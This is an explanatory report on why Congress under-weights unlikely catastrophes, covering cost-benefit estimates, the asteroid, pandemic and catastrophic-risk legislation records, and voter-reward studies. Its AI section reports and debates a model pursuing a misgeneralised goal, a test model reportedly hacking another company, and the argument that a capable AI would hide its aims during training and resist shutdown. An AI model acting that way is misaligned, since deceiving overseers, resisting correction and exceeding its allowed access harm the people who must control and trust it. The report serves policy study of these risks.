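# Why legislatures under-weight unlikely technological catastrophes, and what is known about attention and expertise in Congress

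## What does it mean to under-weight an unlikely catastrophe?

A low-probability, high-impact risk is unlikely to strike in any given year but would do very great harm if it did. Nuclear war, a severe pandemic and a supervolcanic eruption are standard examples. Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*) defines two terms for the worst of these dangers. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide, and an existential risk is the potential for human extinction. Congress adopted both definitions in 2022 without setting a minimum probability for either. The policy research organisation RAND examined six such dangers, including artificial intelligence (AI), in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024).

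A legislature under-weights a risk when it gives the risk less money, time or law than is justified by the expected harm and the cost of reducing it. Critics often say that legislatures neglect unlikely catastrophes, though others complain that governments overreact to whatever frightens people. Critics who see neglect usually want prevention, which means spending or rules that come before a disaster and make it less likely or less harmful. Relief is spending after a disaster to help its victims.

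### A worked example

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A disaster that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 10 million people has an expected loss of 0.001 × 10,000,000, or 10,000 deaths a year. That is about a quarter of annual American road deaths, which Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* puts at roughly 41,000.

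Road deaths happen every day, but in 999 years out of 1,000 the disaster does not happen, and the money spent on preventing it looks wasted. The chance that it happens is about 0.2% during a two-year term in the House of Representatives, 0.6% during a six-year Senate term, and 3% during a thirty-year career.

It is just as hard to tell whether a preventive programme has worked. Suppose a programme halves the risk, to 1 in 2,000 a year. The chance of seeing no disaster in fifty years is 95% without the programme and just under 98% with it, so a clean record is almost no evidence of success. The programme still saves an expected 5,000 lives a year. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of one life saved through small reductions in many people's risk was $11.8 million in 2021. If all the victims would be Americans, the programme is worth about $59 billion a year. Congress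 would therefore be under-weighting the risk if it refused to pay $10 billion a year for the programme, but not if it refused to pay $100 billion a year, although the danger is the same in both cases.

### Why under-weighting is hard to prove

Real legislatures do not have these numbers, but Shulman and Thornley try to estimate them for the United States. They define a global catastrophe as any event that kills at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the risk over the next hundred years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley derive a combined risk of 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade, from his figures. They then list measures, from prototype vaccines to research on AI safety, that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that together these would cut the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage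 points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At a deliberately low $7 million a life, discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion. They conclude that the United States is "seriously underspending" on prevention.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure by asking the reader to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and to accept that the measures would avert a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They call this a low bar, and it may be. But if the true effect were 0.05 points, the benefit on the same cautious assumptions would be $323 billion, which is below the cost ceiling, so the benefit would no longer be shown to exceed the cost. On the assumptions they consider more realistic (0.5 points, $11.8 million a life, a 3% discount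 rate), the benefit is over twenty times the cost. Nobody has measured what the package would do, so choosing between these results is a matter of judgement.

Shulman and Thornley's case is strongest for pandemics, because past outbreaks show roughly how often to expect them. Outbreaks as damaging as Covid-19 have come about once a century, and one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year. New technologies have no such record, and even the nuclear record is too short to narrow the estimates much. They cite an estimate of between 0.02% and 0.5% for the yearly chance of a war between the United States and Russia arising from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. The chance of eighty years without such a war is 98% at the lower figure and 67% at the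 higher, so its absence would be unsurprising at either.

A further difficulty is that a disaster worth averting on its own may not be worth averting alongside another, even if everyone agrees on the numbers. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) works through a case with two future disasters, each of which would halve consumption. Society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to avert either one, and averting either costs 35%, so each is worth averting on its own. But paying to avert one leaves society poorer, which makes further sacrifice hurt more, and averting the other is then worth only 33%. Society therefore does best to avert only one. This result matters only for projects big enough to change consumption across the whole economy. A package costing $40 billion a year is too small, so the result does not undermine Shulman and Thornley's conclusion. A proposal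 to halt the development of AI might be big enough, if the benefits forgone were as large as the industry expects.

### The argument that AI could cause extinction

With AI, people first dispute whether the danger is real. According to the extinction-risk argument, developers may build superintelligence (AI that would outperform humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) before they can control it, and it could kill everyone. The argument has five steps, and each has critics.

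1. Developers build superintelligence. AI keeps improving, and once AI systems can do AI research they speed up the making of their own successors. The main objection is that current methods will stall. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), an essay from a Washington think tank, cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also found no evidence that AI agents were close to doing research at the level of a human technician. That part has aged badly. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from September 2026, describes very large gains within a year in AI's ability to accelerate AI research.

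2. They fail to give it the goals they intend. Training reinforces whatever earns a high score, which may not be what the designers wanted. Shulman and Thornley describe a model that learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When the experimenters moved the coin, the model went on heading right. Critics answer that such failures have been small and that people have been able to correct them, which Shulman and Thornley concede of the cases so far. The reply is weaker than it was. In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

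3. The system resists correction. A system that people have switched off cannot reach its goal, whatever the goal is, so a sufficiently capable one would have reason to hide its aims during training and to gain power afterwards. The objection is that AI systems are tools, with no purposes of their own. Brookings accepts that they are tools and finds little comfort in it: a machine told only to make paper clips would still do better at the task if nobody could stop it. Whether real systems will pursue goals that single-mindedly is an open question.

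4. Developers deploy it anyway. Companies and countries in a race cut corners, and the one that most underestimates the danger is the likeliest to go first. Against this, some expect people to see the danger and stop short. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the name "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI" to the scenario it associates with Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and sceptic. The same paper observes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned chances of disaster of about 10–25% and have gone on building, which does not help LeCun's side.

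5. It kills everyone. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, thinks this very hard to do. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* he explains that the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, and that a disease fatal to 99.99% of people would spare more than 800,000. An AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade humans to help while hiding its actions, and keep itself running after society had collapsed. Yet he does not rule it out. A combination of engineered pathogens might come close, and a few hundred megatons of the most potent greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. His objection also leaves a good deal standing, since an AI disaster that spared a million people would still be a catastrophe by any definition above.

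The conclusion requires all five steps, so its probability is the product of each step's probability given the steps before it. If each step has an 80% chance, the result is 33%; at 50% each, it is 3%. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks up a similar argument in this way. Carlsmith warns that the result may depend on how many premises an author chooses, because people are reluctant to call any single premise nearly certain. Using fewer premises, however, hides how many things must be true together. He also notes that catastrophe could come by routes that skip some of the premises. In May 2022, he estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%.

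### Is the probability low?

Some of those building AI put the danger at 10% or more, which most people would not call "low-probability". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He was giving his personal view, and he called the risk from today's models low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has said 10–20%, according to Axios. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 25% for things going "really, really badly", a wider category than extinction. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) revisits a large survey of AI researchers in which answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

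Sceptics regard such figures as baseless. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the fullest case, drawing on a months-long forecasting tournament that began in 2022. The median AI expert in the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", a person with training and a strong record in forecasting, put it at 0.38%. If both groups assume the same loss from extinction, the expected loss is about eight times as large under the experts' estimate.

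| Estimate | Chance of extinction from AI | Expected American deaths per year | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | above 10% within a decade | above 3.3 million | CBS News |
| Median AI expert in the tournament | 3% by 2100 | about 127,000 | *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* |
| Median superforecaster | 0.38% by 2100 | about 16,000 | *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* |
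| LeCun | below 0.01% | below 330 | *The Economics of p(doom)* |

The death figures are calculated for a population of 330 million, with the risk spread evenly over the period, which is assumed to be a century for LeCun. The largest figure is ten thousand times the smallest.

The sceptical essay questions the basis for these numbers. Insurers estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, but there is no comparable set of past cases for superintelligence. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts by combining a count of small ones with physics, but nobody has a theory of that quality for AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and their record on other questions cannot show that this judgement is reliable. In one thought experiment, a forecaster who never goes below 1%, even for far rarer events, would need to make on the order of a hundred million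 forecasts before a standard scoring rule revealed the error.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that risk management rarely has anything better than rough judgements. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials to draw on, and they were right. This is a fair defence of acting on such judgements, but not of any particular probability estimate. The sceptical essay still favours policies that help across a range of estimates, but it rejects restrictions on AI development, arguing that those who want to limit freedom must justify their probabilities.

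The disagreement over risk estimates may matter less than it seems for cheap measures. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over a decade for work on AI safety and governance. At $11.8 million a life, spending $1 billion a year pays for itself if it averts 85 expected deaths annually. That requires cutting the risk by about half of one per cent on the superforecasters' median estimate, but by at least a quarter on LeCun's, which would be much harder.

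For these reasons, inaction is not a safe sign of under-weighting. In December 2023 Omaar (2023), an analyst at a technology think tank, told a Senate forum that fears about AI resembled the earlier fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. She added that policymakers cannot know which experts are right about the future. A senator who weighed her points against the five steps and sided with the sceptics has made a judgement, possibly a mistaken one, but has the same voting record as a senator who has never met the argument. Low concern is not a reliable sign that someone has considered the argument and rejected it, either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that even among AI experts, those least familiar with AI safety were the least worried, although people who think the risk absurd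 may also be the least inclined to read about it. There is little evidence on how many legislators know the argument.

### How Congress works

A legislator who accepts the argument still has to get legislation through Congress. All 435 House members are up for election every two years. Senators serve six-year terms, and about a third of the 100 Senate seats are up at each of those elections.

Most of the detailed work happens in committees. Each committee can write bills and hold hearings on a set range of subjects, called its jurisdiction. At hearings, members question witnesses, usually in public. Members' personal staff answer constituents and advise on votes across every subject, while committee staff tend to specialise.

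After a member introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to one or more committees. Most bills go no further, because committees do not have to consider them. If the committee approves a bill, the whole chamber may debate it and vote. Both the House and the Senate pass bills by simple majority, but senators can prolong debate, and ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, more than either party usually holds. The main exception is a special procedure for certain budget bills. Both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign or veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. A bill that has not completed these steps when the two-year Congress ends lapses, and its supporters must start again. Even after a law creates a prevention programme, the money for it generally comes through separate spending bills, which Congress takes up every year.

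## Does Congress neglect unlikely disasters, or overreact to them?

Scholars disagree about whether governments do too little or too much about risks, so a report on why they neglect some risks first has to establish that they do. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in *Catastrophe* (2004) that governments do far too little about the most extreme dangers. Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, has collected cases in which a frightened public pushed governments into doing too much.

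### The argument that governments do too little

Posner focuses on four dangers: a large asteroid impact, a particle-accelerator accident that would turn the Earth into a small lump of exotic matter, abrupt climate change, and an attack with an engineered pathogen. According to *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, Posner quickly dismissed hostile superintelligent machines because building them would take decades of further scientific progress.

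His main tool, which he calls inverse cost-benefit analysis, is to divide a government's yearly spending on avoiding a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the yearly probability at which the spending would equal the expected loss. If the best estimate of the real probability is much higher, he concludes that the government should spend more.

Posner assumes that an asteroid two kilometres wide would kill 1.5 billion people and values each life at $2 million, for a loss of $3 quadrillion. Spending on the danger was about $4 million a year. Dividing that spending by the loss gives an implied probability of roughly 1 in 750 million a year, but the estimated chance of such an impact is about 1 in 250,000, some three thousand times higher. For bioterrorism, Posner divides spending of $2 billion a year by a loss of $1 quadrillion and gets an implied probability of 2 in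 a million. Parson guesses that the true figure is at least 1 in 10,000. For abrupt climate change, however, Parson corrects Posner's numbers and finds that spending may have been about right.

Parson accepts Posner's conclusion but considers the method weak because it ignores what the extra money would buy. However large the loss, the right amount to spend on prevention is nothing if no available measure can make the disaster less likely, and only a small sum if that sum would remove the danger altogether. A large gap between spending and expected loss is a reason to look for useful measures, but it does not show that any exist.

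Posner's *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006) considers a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century, or 2,500 a year on average. Sirens, broadcasts and lessons in recognising the warning signs would be worth their cost. Moving everyone away from the coast would save more people, but in most places it would cost more than it was worth. In a post in the Becker-Posner Archive (2011), written after the Japanese earthquake and tsunami, he adds that a government can sometimes wait until a disaster begins and then limit the damage, for example by quarantining the first people infected in an epidemic.

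In Project Syndicate's *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, Posner suggests several reasons why there were no tsunami sirens around the Indian Ocean in 2004. A once-in-a-century disaster will probably not happen while a given politician is in office, so neglecting it is unlikely to damage a career. Officials have so much to attend to that they ignore risks below a high threshold. Small and poor countries rely on rich ones to deal with global dangers, and rich ones hesitate to reward that reliance. Voters tend to treat a very low probability as zero. These explanations are plausible, but Posner does not test them against each other.

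Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, calls the problem the "tragedy of the uncommons". The name plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource each take too much of it. In his 2005 review of Posner's book, Wiener points out that societies often escape that tragedy because prices rise as the resource becomes scarce, and people notice in time to make rules. A rare catastrophe may arrive without warning and leave nobody able to apply the lesson. In *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016), Wiener argues that this inability to learn from experience is a better reason to act early than uncertainty is.

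The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's lecture summary, *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, lists three of the mechanisms Wiener has in mind. Unavailability means that people underrate a danger when no example comes to mind. Mass numbing means that concern fails to grow with the number of victims. Underdeterrence means that fear of punishment loses its force when the disaster might destroy the courts and electorates that would impose it. Wiener also argues that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes and less about familiar, vivid dangers. If he is right, a legislature that follows public opinion will under-weight rare catastrophes.

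But nobody can guard against every conceivable catastrophe. Wiener observes that the less likely the disasters we consider, the more of them we can imagine, until setting priorities becomes nearly impossible. Precautions can also create new dangers. For example, trying to deflect an asteroid might break it into several pieces that are more likely to hit.

### The argument that they do too much

Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, describes a different mistake, which people make when a danger arouses strong emotion. They focus on how bad the outcome would be and give little thought to how likely it is, so they may demand costly protection against something that will almost certainly never happen to them.

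*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) describes an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. Some imagined a 1% chance of the bad outcome and others a 99% chance.

| Bad outcome | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
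| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay only about one and a half times as much to avoid a 99% chance of a shock as to avoid a 1% chance, though the shock is 99 times as likely. If $10 is a fair price for avoiding the near-certain shock, avoiding the 1% chance is worth about 10 cents, but people offered $7. Zeckhauser and Sunstein also asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the question described the cancer in gruesome terms, a tenfold difference in the risk did not affect the answers.

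These were hypothetical questions put to private individuals, and a legislature might behave differently. Zeckhauser and Sunstein expect it to behave much the same, partly because politicians respond to frightened voters and can earn credit for acting. People who demand protection from an environmental hazard often do not pay for it, so the cost does little to restrain them. As evidence, they cite episodes such as the halt to new American nuclear plants after the Three Mile Island accident. Sunstein also cites the alarms over abandoned waste dumps, the pesticide Alar and anthrax.

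The best figures are for counter-terrorism. According to *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, the United States spent about $25 billion a year on domestic counter-terrorism before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that total rose by about $75 billion over the next decade or so. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart calculated that, to justify its cost, the increase would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, like the car bomb that failed to explode in New York's Times Square in 2010. For attacks on the scale of 11 September, Stewart and Mueller put the break-even point at more than one a year.

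The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally favours lower government spending, published a later estimate in *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017). It put the cost of domestic counter-terrorism at $72 billion in 2016. If each life saved is valued at $15 million, a figure from a study for the Department of Homeland Security, this spending would have to prevent 4,800 deaths a year to justify its cost. Islamist extremists had killed about seven people a year in the United States since 2001.

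The comparison with seven deaths is weaker than it looks, because seven is the toll with the protection in place. The break-even figure avoids that problem, but rare disasters could still justify the spending. If it removed a 1% yearly chance of a nuclear attack that would kill 480,000 people, it would save an expected 4,800 lives a year and justify its whole cost. That is a large effect to claim, and Zeckhauser and Sunstein mention numerous tests in which airport screening failed to find weapons. The measures have also done harm. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* attributes 2,300 deaths by the end of 2003 to fear of flying and the inconvenience of extra screening, which led people to drive instead, though driving is more dangerous. Congress probably overspent here, but by how much depends on the probability one assigns to attacks far worse than any so far.

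Voters may not have required it. Mueller and Stewart argue that restrained responses to terrorism have often proved politically acceptable.

### How both can be right

Posner and Sunstein disagree less than readers might expect from their titles. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and Zeckhauser and Sunstein accept that this habit can cause either neglect or overreaction. Terrorism gets more than its share of money after an attack, because everybody can recall one, but engineered pandemics get less than their share until the first one happens. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein recommends vivid reminders to counter neglect but warns that they can also cause overreaction.

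If this account is right, spending on a danger will jump after a frightening event and then fade, and dangers without such an event will get little, however large their expected loss. This is hard to check against the examples above because each side chose cases that suited it. In the review, Wiener makes the same complaint about Jared Diamond's *Collapse*, which studied failed societies without properly comparing them with ones that survived. The complaint applies equally to lists of public panics and lists of ignored warnings.

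Following what Congress did about the same danger over many years is more informative. Its records on asteroids, pandemics and catastrophic risk in general are each long enough to examine, though three cases are too few to answer the question.

### Asteroids

Parson puts the expected loss from asteroid impacts at 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year worldwide, almost all from the largest and rarest impacts. No asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history, though one that exploded over Siberia in 1908 flattened forest. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so their share of the expected loss is roughly 42 to 420 deaths a year. The Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $11.8 million, so avoiding those deaths would be worth about $0.5 billion to $5 billion a year.

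Congress took an interest in asteroids in the 1990s, especially after fragments of a comet struck Jupiter in July 1994. In 1998 NASA, the US space agency, told Congress that it would find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least one kilometre across within ten years. In the mid-2000s it was still spending only $4 million a year on mapping large asteroids, out of a budget of more than $10 billion, according to Project Syndicate. Even so, NASA met its goal only about three years late, announcing in 2011 that astronomers had found 911 of an estimated 981 asteroids of that size.

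In December 2005 Congress set a harder target in the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, part of that year's NASA authorisation law. The act gave NASA fifteen years to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across. NASA replied in 2007 that it could not afford a new programme. In 2010 the National Research Council reported that no administration had requested new funds for the survey and that Congress had appropriated none.

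Funding came later, with annual spending on near-Earth objects rising from $4 million in fiscal 2009 to $40 million in fiscal 2014, according to NASA's inspector general, who also found that astronomers had located only about 10% of the 140-metre objects. Spending reached about $150 million by fiscal 2019, much of it for a deflection test. The test succeeded in September 2022, when NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit around a larger one. But when the survey's deadline passed at the end of 2020, astronomers had found only about 40% of the objects. In 2022 NASA committed to launching a dedicated space telescope by June 2028, at a cost of about $1.2 billion.

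This looks like neglect, but only of the smaller part of the risk. Nearly all the expected deaths come from the largest asteroids, so the 1998 survey dealt with most of the risk for a few million dollars a year. When astronomers track a large object, they either find that it is on a safe path or can give people years of warning. The objects not yet found could destroy a city or a region, but they account for a small share of the expected loss and are much harder to detect. Starting with the largest asteroids was sensible, even if it happened partly because nobody would pay to find the rest.

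Asteroid spending rose after a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February 2013, injuring about 1,500 people. But it had already grown fivefold between 2009 and 2012, to about $20 million, so alarm over the meteor doesn't explain the whole increase.

### Pandemics

Pandemics kill far more often than asteroids do, and Congress has spent far more on pandemics. It has made most of its large grants during emergencies.

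The best evidence that Congress will pay to prepare for a pandemic that has not begun is its response to bird flu. In 2005 a strain was killing people in Asia, and experts feared that it would begin to spread easily from person to person. It had killed no Americans. President George W. Bush asked for $7.1 billion that November, two months after its preparations for Hurricane Katrina had embarrassed the government, and Congress gave him $6.1 billion in two instalments. Much of the money went to preparations such as vaccine factories and drug stockpiles.

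| Request | Amount requested | Amount Congress provided |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic flu, November 2005 | $7.1 billion | $6.1 billion |
| Ebola, November 2014 | $6.2 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Zika, February 2016 | $1.9 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Future pandemics and biological threats, March 2022 | $88.2 billion over five years | Not enacted |

The Ebola and Zika money came during outbreaks, and a good deal of it paid for the response rather than for preparation.

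Routine programmes fared worse between emergencies. The Hospital Preparedness Program, which helps hospitals prepare for mass casualties and epidemics, received $515 million in fiscal 2004. By fiscal 2020, which began a few months before Covid-19 appeared, its funding had fallen to about $276 million, before adjusting for inflation. Congress then approved about $4.6 trillion for the Covid-19 response and economic relief, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. That is more than 700 times what Congress had provided for pandemic flu in 2005 and 2006.

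Even during the Covid-19 pandemic, Congress did not fund either of the Biden administration's two proposed packages to prepare for future pandemics. The first, published in September 2021, would have cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years. The second, submitted in March 2022, was the $88.2 billion request in the table. Congress did create a White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022. By then it had also had difficulty agreeing on money for Covid-19 itself. In March 2022, House leaders removed $15.6 billion of Covid-19 funding from a spending bill because members objected to paying for part of it with aid already promised to the states.

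Refusing the $88.2 billion package looks like under-weighting, and is much harder to defend than the missed asteroid deadline. The package would have cost $17.6 billion a year, while pandemics like Covid-19 cost the United States an expected $160 billion a year on Shulman and Thornley's figures. The package would have paid for itself if it had cut that loss by only 11%, through fewer pandemics or milder ones. Vaccines available a few months sooner might well have done that, though no one has shown that the package would have delivered them.

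Congress also doesn't always fund preparation for vivid dangers. It approved most of what the president asked for during the 2005 scare, which killed no Americans, but almost none of the 2022 request to prepare for the next pandemic, after Covid-19 had killed more than a million. One possible reason is fatigue after trillions of dollars in emergency spending. Another is that the 2005 request was for a specific threat and a fairly short list of purchases, whereas the 2022 request covered vaccines, laboratories, surveillance and the public health workforce, to protect against diseases not yet identified.

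### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Congress first addressed these dangers as a group in December 2022, when it enacted the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill, which it almost always passes. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, had proposed the act that summer. Its definitions of global catastrophic and existential risk are in Title 6 of the U.S. Code.

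The act instructed the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess the risks over the next thirty years. They had to report to Congress within a year and must repeat the assessment every ten years. FEMA then had to write and test a strategy for keeping civilians safe and supplied through a catastrophe. Even this law deals mainly with coping with disasters after they happen, and it does not set a spending level for making any of them less likely.

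RAND carried out the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security and published it in October 2024, ten months after the legal deadline. It covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and concluded that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade. Its recommendations included more research to reduce the uncertainties and plans that would work even where the estimates were poor.

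No committee has to act on such a report. Within three months of the report's publication, President Trump had taken office and set up a council to review FEMA, an agency he had talked of abolishing. Congress had passed a law about unlikely catastrophes with little controversy, but the law required almost nothing of Congress itself.

### What the asteroid survey had in its favour

The first asteroid survey remains the clearest success of the three. Parson explains why the danger was unusually easy to handle. Of Posner's four risks, it was the only one whose probability scientists could estimate objectively, by tracking objects in space and studying old craters. Reducing it only required spending public money efficiently, and no other social value was at stake. The task was also specific enough for NASA to report progress as a percentage, cost a few million dollars a year, and faced no opposing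 lobby.

Pandemics also have a usable record of past outbreaks, so a calculable probability is not enough. Unlike the asteroid survey, preparedness is never finished. Hospitals and laboratories need money every year, and every year Congress can give them a little less. The 2022 act was cheap and had no organised opponents, which helped it pass, but it did not identify a task that would make a catastrophe less likely once completed. There are too few cases to tell which of the asteroid survey's advantages mattered most.

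AI has few of these features. Estimates of the danger differ by a factor of thousands, and AI safety research is cheap, but nobody can say when it would be finished. Proposals to restrict AI development present a choice like those Parson describes for particle accelerators and bioterrorism, where reducing the risk means limiting what scientists may do. He doubted that any calculation would settle such a choice, because people disagree about how much caution to give up for knowledge and power.

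## Do voters reward politicians for preventing disasters?

Posner explained the missing tsunami sirens partly by assuming that a politician who neglects a rare disaster is unlikely to suffer for it. Researchers can more easily test whether voters reward politicians for preparing for common disasters, because the United States has floods, storms and fires every year, records federal spending on them, and holds a presidential election every four years.

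### Relief wins votes and preparedness does not

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compiled data on nearly all of the 3,141 US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county and election, they recorded the vote share of the party holding the White House, the damage from natural disasters over the previous three years, and federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness over the same period. Relief spending consisted of crop-loss payments to farmers, grants to families and the cost of clearing debris. Preparedness spending included flood-control works, hurricane planning and training for firefighters.

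From 1985 to 2004, natural disasters did an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year, in 2008 prices, while the federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief spending rose from $5.00 a person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68.18 in the three years before the 2004 election. Preparedness spending, excluding a programme of fire department grants that mostly concerned terrorism, fell from $1.41 to $0.53 a person over the same period.

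Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself at other elections, because counties that receive a lot of disaster money differ from other counties in many ways. They removed the national swing for or against the president's party, and adjusted for disaster damage and for the party's previous vote in the county. Adjusting for the previous vote matters because administrations favoured their supporters. Each extra percentage point of the vote at the last election was associated with 1.8% more relief.

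Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of 0.77 percentage points in the vote for the president's party, or about one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. When Healy and Malhotra separated payments to individuals from spending on whole communities, they found that only the payments to individuals won votes. Their estimates imply the following changes when spending rises from $1 to $10 a person.

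| Federal spending | Change in vote share (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Relief paid to individuals | +0.89 | +0.46 to +1.32 |
| Relief spent on communities | −0.09 | −0.62 to +0.45 |
| Preparedness spent on communities | −0.17 | −0.46 to +0.12 |

The range for preparedness spending is narrow enough to rule out a reward close to the one for payments to individuals. The range for community relief is wider, so this spending could still win a few votes.

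### How they arrive at $15 for every dollar

Healy and Malhotra tested whether a county suffered less disaster damage after receiving more preparedness funding in the previous two election cycles. A 1% increase in funding was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage.

1. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million nationally, so 1% of it is $6.7 million.
2. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so 0.105% of it is $49.4 million.
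3. Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar within a single four-year cycle.
4. A levee keeps working after that, so they add the benefits of later cycles. They shrink the benefit by about a third per cycle to allow for 4% annual interest and 6% annual wear. The total is about $15.

The estimate is imprecise: carrying the standard error through the same steps gives a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27. Even $3 would be a good return, but the estimate is an average for projects the government chose to fund. Healy and Malhotra point out that if the government chose the most urgent projects first, the next one would save less. They still calculate that spending an extra $1 a person ($291 million in all) would have left the country about $4 billion better off. If voters had rewarded preparedness as they rewarded relief, that extra dollar would also have earned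 the president's party about 0.22 percentage points of the vote.

### What the election returns cannot show

Healy and Malhotra studied how voters reward the president's party, but members of Congress may face different incentives. In a preliminary check on Senate elections, the estimated reward for preparedness was also near zero, but the estimates were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

The disasters in the study were also frequent. In 95% of cases, a county had suffered at least one event causing $50,000 or more of damage in the three years before an election. Voters could therefore regularly see whether preparations worked. They would have almost no chance to see this for a disaster that comes once in a thousand years, so they are unlikely to reward preparing for one more than they reward preparing for frequent disasters. The $15 figure should not be used to estimate the return on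 preparing for such a rare disaster.

The most serious gap in this evidence is that voters may never have noticed the preparedness spending, which came to about a dollar per person over three years. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage. They found that larger projects did not win more votes, but voters can overlook a large budget item too. Projects that began and finished within one presidential term, for which the incumbent could more easily claim credit, also won no votes. Relief spending in the last year before an election had about the same effect as relief spending over three years, so voters were not responding only to recent spending. Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic only in the sense that they are unwilling to pay for protection until a disaster has happened.

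Results from one programme suggest that publicity could help politicians win votes for disaster preparation. In the late 1990s FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters, and worked publicly with local businesses and community leaders. The change in the Democratic vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 percentage points more favourable to Democrats in those counties than elsewhere. The grants alone cannot explain a difference this large. If they won votes at the same rate as relief spending, $1 million would have won about 37 votes. However, FEMA chose the communities, and Healy and Malhotra could not rule out other differences between them and the rest of the country.

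Relief doesn't always win votes, either. The federal government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina, but the Republicans lost heavily in the 2006 and 2008 elections. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered the mishandled rescue, which had dominated the news, rather than the money that followed.

Voters can be rational when they reward disaster relief. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) argues that a shock such as a disaster changes what voters can learn about an incumbent, so rational voters can change their votes even if they do not blame anyone for the weather. Voters can see how a government copes with a flood, but they learn little about the people who paid for a levee if high water has never tested it.

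### Why rational voters might punish prevention

Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a mathematical model in which fully rational voters get less prevention than is good for them. Prevention costs money immediately but brings benefits over many years. Voters don't know politicians' motives, so a voter who sees a new flood barrier cannot tell whether the incumbent wanted to protect the town or to enrich a friend.

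An example with invented numbers shows how this can hurt an honest incumbent. Suppose 80% of politicians are honest and propose a barrier only when the town needs one, which happens in 30% of terms. The other 20% propose one every term because a friend will get the contract.

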